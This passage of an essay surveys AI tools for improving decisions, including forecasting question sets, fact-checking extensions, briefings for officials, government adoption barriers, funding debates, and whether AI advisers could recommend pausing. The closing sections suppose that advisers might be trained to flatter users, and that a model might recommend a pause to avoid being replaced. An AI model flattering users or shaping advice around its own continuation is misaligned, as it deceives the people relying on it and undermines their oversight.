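| Finnveden, 2024 | Automatic forecasting questions; experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | AI companies and governments | Lasting gains, and early proof of what AI advice can do |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | AI advice for collective decisions | Governments and the wider public | Help with many challenges at once |
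| Forethought, 2025 | Forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and treaty verification | Institutions facing the largest risks | Protective tools could arrive before the dangers |
| Forethought, 2026 | Claim checking, personal decision aids, forecasting and coordination | Individuals, groups and institutions | Fewer mistakes and less conflict |
| FLF, 2025–26 | Pilot projects and shared knowledge bases | Researchers and funders, then others | AI can do the patient work that good investigations need |

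The agendas also differ over how many people should do this work. In 2025, Forethought suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risks (threats of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects) should already focus on speeding up useful AI applications, including tools for safety research. It thought the right share could later exceed half. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours calls for only a few hundred people. It wants a small number of entrepreneurial people to test the field before many more join, because there are few jobs, nobody yet knows which projects help most, and some could do harm.

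### Choosing between two projects

Finnveden would choose projects that will still be useful as models improve, that industry won't do anyway, and that show powerful organisations what AI advice can achieve. Work that depends on people should also start early. 80,000 Hours adds that a project should not advance dangerous AI abilities and should be more useful to people with good aims than to people with bad ones.

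A small team might have to choose between building a large set of forecasting questions and building a browser extension that checks the claims on any page. The question set should last longer, because developers can reuse it with each new model. The resulting scores are also easy to show to a sceptical official. In 2024, Finnveden worried that models were not quite good enough to write questions and find the answers reliably. That is less of a concern now that AI forecasters have roughly matched superforecasters.

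Their success also means a standard question set is no longer neglected. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, told applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that any new test of forecasting accuracy would need a strong case for improving on existing ones. It was more interested in tests of whether forecasts are relevant to decisions. Another thousand questions about share prices would therefore add little. The team could add more by asking how many households will lose power if the government delays new data centres, and how many if it doesn't. It could also record people's forecasts before and after they get AI advice, since nobody could reconstruct those later.

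The browser extension does worse on most of Finnveden's tests. General assistants can already check a page on request, and the next model may do it better than the team's carefully written software. The extension is less likely to impress ministers, because they have staff to check claims for them. But there is a reason to start it early, since it takes years to earn readers' trust, collect their ratings and build a public record of corrected errors.

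The extension is probably the safer of the two. 80,000 Hours warns that work on forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, and so better able to disempower people. Coefficient Giving considered a similar risk before offering its grants, but judged the grants too small, and too focused on specific uses of AI, to do more harm than good.

If the aim is to improve decisions at AI companies and in government, the question set should come first. A team more worried about public debate, or about a careless rival's fact-checker becoming the default, could reasonably choose the extension. Either way, the team should start with the work that AI won't speed up. Suppose the project needs 12 months to collect data from people and 12 months of programming, the team can do only one of these tasks at a time, and AI will make programming 12 times faster a year from now. If the team collects the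 data first, it finishes in 13 months. If it programs first, it needs 24, and if it waits a year before starting, it needs 25.

### Ways to speed up a tool

Useful products can arrive long after they become possible. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines did not arrive until late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

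The best way to shorten such a delay depends on its cause. If a tool lacks training data, developers can collect it. For example, Forethought suggests that a record of past mistakes could help AI systems warn people before they repeat them, and that researchers could save the working notes and conversations they now throw away. If developers can't tell whether a tool is improving, they need a benchmark, a standard test with a score. It gives companies a target and can let a model practise without a person grading each attempt. A prize for a better benchmark might therefore achieve more than paying people to collect data.

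Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure to follow, can make an existing model more useful, even if the benefit lasts only until the next model arrives. Computing power will matter more as AI takes over research, because the people who allocate it will increasingly decide which tools improve. Forethought wants to persuade company leaders and governments in advance to set aside some computing power for protective uses.

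When the technology works but nobody adopts it, a simpler interface, better privacy protection or a trusted brand may increase adoption more than a better model would. An early version can also show investors that people want the product.

#### Planning for abundant AI labour

Some useful work is currently too laborious for anyone to attempt. Forethought imagines a database that checks how each new piece of information affects an organisation's existing beliefs and flags when the organisation may need to rethink its strategy. Suppose a ministry relies on 5,000 assumptions and receives 200 reports a day. Comparing every report with every assumption would take a million checks a day. At a minute per check, this would occupy about 2,080 people working eight hours each. If AI could do each check for a tenth of a cent, they would cost $1,000 a day.

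Even with cheap labour, a system that wrongly raised the alarm in 1% of its checks would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. The ministry would need other software to filter them, and a way to tell whether the filter was discarding real warnings. Planners should therefore expect AI to make reading and comparing cheap before it makes judgement reliable.

Offices can prepare by picking tasks with clear inputs and outputs that they repeat often. They can write down how they do each one and keep examples of good work. For instance, a team that assesses the risks of new laws could save its best assessments with the reasons for each conclusion.

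### Whose reasoning matters most

Finnveden puts AI companies and governments first, partly because their decisions will matter most. When AI becomes able to transform society, they are also likely to have models and methods that nobody else can use, which will help them build the best advisers. Finnveden would like some teams to work inside AI companies, where they could learn what the staff need and keep working if outside tools could no longer compete.

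A few hundred decision-makers are easier to reach than millions of voters, but building tools for them assumes they would use better information well. That assumption is reasonable if the main danger is an honest mistake, such as a company misjudging how safe its system is, but not if a leader understands the situation and wants to exploit it. In that case, the people who most need help are courts, journalists, voters and the leader's opponents. 80,000 Hours expects the most powerful groups to get the best tools by default, so getting those tools to everyone else will take deliberate effort.

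Public understanding also limits what well-informed leaders can do. A cabinet with strong evidence for closing gene-synthesis firms would still have to persuade the firms, parliament and the public. If they all assumed that AI had fabricated the evidence, the cabinet might have to back down.

Parliamentary committees, auditors and other watchdogs are promising first users. They employ few people, but their job is to examine powerful organisations and report in public. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) imagines secure systems that spot waste or corruption in the US government and alert the relevant congressional committee. Vaintrob also warns that power could shift within government without anyone planning it. Departments that use AI well can handle more work, so they may gradually take over responsibilities from those that don't.

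### Decision aids for officials

Forethought calls one group of tools "angels-on-the-shoulder", software that helps people make better decisions as they go about their work. Some of these tools would be suitable for anyone. A recommender system could choose articles and videos that users would later be glad to have seen, instead of whatever holds their attention now. A learning system could fit short lessons into a person's normal activities.

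Automated deep briefings would probably be the most useful tool for officials. The software would identify the decisions an official faces and prepare the relevant facts. Before an energy minister met a data-centre company, for example, it might set out how much power the company wants, what it has promised elsewhere and which estimates experts dispute. A coaching tool could then prompt the minister to consider what evidence would change the decision.

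Briefings can mislead by omission, and a busy minister is unlikely to notice. An office could reduce that risk by having two independently trained systems each prepare the briefing and a staff member look into the differences.

A "guardian angel" would run in the background and warn users when they were about to do something they might regret. Such mistakes may be rare, so even an accurate system could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an official takes 100 actions a week, one of them a serious mistake. If the software catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, it will give about 5.75 warnings a week, of which 0.8 will be right:

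0.8 / (0.8 + 4.95) = 14%

Only one warning in seven would be justified. Officials might accept so many false alarms before signing a treaty, but they would probably turn the software off if it interrupted every email.

#### Procurement, secrecy and distrust

Government departments have to buy and approve these tools before officials can use them. Vaintrob says the US government has too few technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems and records that are hard to combine. In early 2025, the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies, including those that would help govern AI, had much less experience with the technology.

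Secrecy is another barrier, because officials can't use a model to brief them on documents they aren't allowed to give it. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that US agencies could run in their own cloud systems, which could make security rules easier to meet. Distrust is a problem even when the technology is available. Officials who try a new tool gain little if it works and may get the blame if it fails.

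Access has improved since then, but unevenly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found in April that US agencies were adopting AI faster and more widely than before, but that a handful of large ones still accounted for most of the use. Brookings drew partly on agencies' lists of their AI projects, which don't establish whether the officials who would handle an intelligence explosion can use a leading model with secret documents. It is unclear how many could in late 2026.

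A constant delay does more harm when AI improves faster. If a government is always 18 months behind and some measure of AI ability doubles each year, the best available models will be 2.8 times as capable as the government's by that measure. If it doubles every six months, they will be eight times as capable.

Rushing to adopt AI could also do harm. Whoever controls a government's AI systems may be able to steer its decisions or read its secrets, and departments that automate in a crisis will have less time to test what they buy. Vaintrob therefore recommends steps that make adoption faster and safer. For example, one agency could accept another's security checks instead of repeating them, and the government could pay technical staff enough to compete with private employers.

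Vaintrob would also prepare emergency teams of outside experts who could join the government if it suddenly needed to adopt AI. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the forum LessWrong objected that officials would still have to approve, buy and learn to use whatever the outsiders had built, which might take as long as building it themselves. This objection is strong for software that no department has seen, but weaker for a tool that officials have already approved and practised with. A tool that the government has signed even a small contract for now could therefore be more useful in a crisis than a better one without a contract.

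### What people have built and funded

FLF offered its fellows $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, to plan and build pilot projects. One of these projects was Deep Future, a scenario-planning agent. Its maker, who writes the newsletter Squishy Computer, was developing it with a small group of early partners and had opened a waiting list. The post introducing it includes no results from users, so it is unclear whether it has helped anyone plan better.

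In summer 2026, the foundation offered about $200,000 in prizes for ways to build reliable, reusable knowledge bases with AI. FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* set three test cases:

- The origins of COVID-19, on which well-informed people still disagree. Six analyses of the same evidence gave results that differed by as much as 23 orders of magnitude.
- Whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. Scientists regard this as settled, but the answer rests on a large body of physics that outsiders find hard to follow.
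- Whether eggs are good for people, which is vague enough that an investigator must first work out what to ask.

A tool that handled all three would be more convincing than one designed for a single controversy. According to the competition's *Judging Criteria*, entries should help people reason meaningfully better than existing commercial research tools do, and should make clear which evidence drives a conclusion. FLF hopes to use the tools in its planning and says that good ones could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year. That would give the tools at least one demanding user, though a foundation choosing grants faces less secrecy and opposition than a government does.

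Other funders have supported related work. The Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free-speech group, jointly award grants for AI and truth-seeking. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* mentions early prototypes, including writing software meant to preserve the user's voice. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, is starting a Transformative AI Fund that will mainly support work on AI safety and governance, but also some forecasting.

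AI-written Community Notes have reached far more people than any of these prototypes. The early versions had obvious faults. *World's First AI Community Note*, by the blogger nathanpmyoung, describes a bot that tended to declare that an event had not happened after seeing only a few search results. By spring 2026, AI writers were using raters' time more efficiently than people were. R Street found that X's volunteers gave 304 ratings for every successful AI note and 908 for every successful human note, although the AI accounts worked on posts that users had already flagged. It estimated that the AI notes saved between $577,000 and $3.4 million of professional fact-checking labour, but this estimate doesn't measure whether readers became better informed.

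#### The argument over forecasting grants

Forecasting has attracted more money and more criticism than most of these tools. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It reasoned that AI companies would fix glaring errors because customers notice them, but might leave subtle biases that do not hurt sales. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes.

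*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is a successful forecaster's post on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. It argues that forecasting's supporters have a solution and are looking for a problem to apply it to, when they should start with the problem. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that senior officials often don't know which risks to watch. Forecasters may then spend weeks perfecting the wording of a question that no official wanted answered.

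A commenter in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* disputes the charge that nobody wants forecasts, saying that ministers' teams in Britain, senior US officials and safety teams at leading AI companies have all used them. But officials can read a forecast without making a better decision. To test whether forecasts help, a funder could offer a forecasting tool to a randomly chosen half of the teams that apply for it, then compare how both halves handled similar decisions a year later.

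There is no good evidence yet that a tool from the fellowship or these grant programmes has improved a major decision. Most of the tools are only prototypes, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove they have failed, but it does favour small experiments over rapid expansion, and 80,000 Hours' figure of a few hundred people over Forethought's 30%. The criticism also suggests first building a tool that helps officials find the questions that matter to their decisions. AI can already forecast well, so this may help them more than slightly more accurate answers would.

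### Could AI advisers recommend slowing down?

Some supporters of these tools hope that AI advisers with good judgement would recommend a pause before an intelligence explosion. This requires AI that can understand the danger but is not yet powerful enough to pose it.

The companies that train the advisers have a reason to prevent such advice. A developer could train a model to stop raising concerns about AI development, or reward it for telling users what they want to hear. Supporters of the idea compare a good adviser to a doctor, who has duties to the public and serves a patient's health even when the patient would prefer different advice.

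Advisers that disagree with one another could make a pause harder. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 10 and a joint race at 6. A company that races alone gets 8, because it wins the market but runs a serious risk of disaster, and the one that pauses alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that its rival will pause, a company can expect:

Pausing: 10p

Racing: 8p + 6(1 − p)

Pausing is better if p is above 75%. Trusted advisers that gave both companies the same warning could raise each company's confidence that the other will pause above that level. But if one company's adviser plays down the danger, so that the company values racing alone at 12, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do. Racing gets it 12 rather than 10 if the rival pauses, and 6 rather than 0 if the rival races. The other company, knowing this, will race too.

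Good judgement may also be hard to develop separately from other abilities, because AI has little data or clear feedback on strategy and philosophy. If developers made AI better at learning from scarce data, they might speed up the intelligence explosion that the advisers were supposed to warn about. They could instead collect examples of good reasoning, or combine several existing models in a structured debate, but nobody has shown that either method would produce an adviser wise enough for this task.

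Even excellent advice might not change a decision. A pause could make a company lose its lead and a government lose its advantage over a rival state, so both would have reasons to look for flaws in the argument for pausing. They might also suspect the AI adviser's motives. A model that helps to build its successor is helping to replace itself, so if it had goals of its own, it might recommend a pause just to avoid being replaced.

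Companies and governments are more likely to accept such advice if they have agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify a pause and who would check it. They could, for example, promise to stop if several independently trained advisers and a panel of outside experts all judged that the next system's safety tests were inadequate. It would be easiest to get them to promise this before they knew what they would lose by pausing. They would find the promise hardest to keep when a rival seemed only weeks behind.
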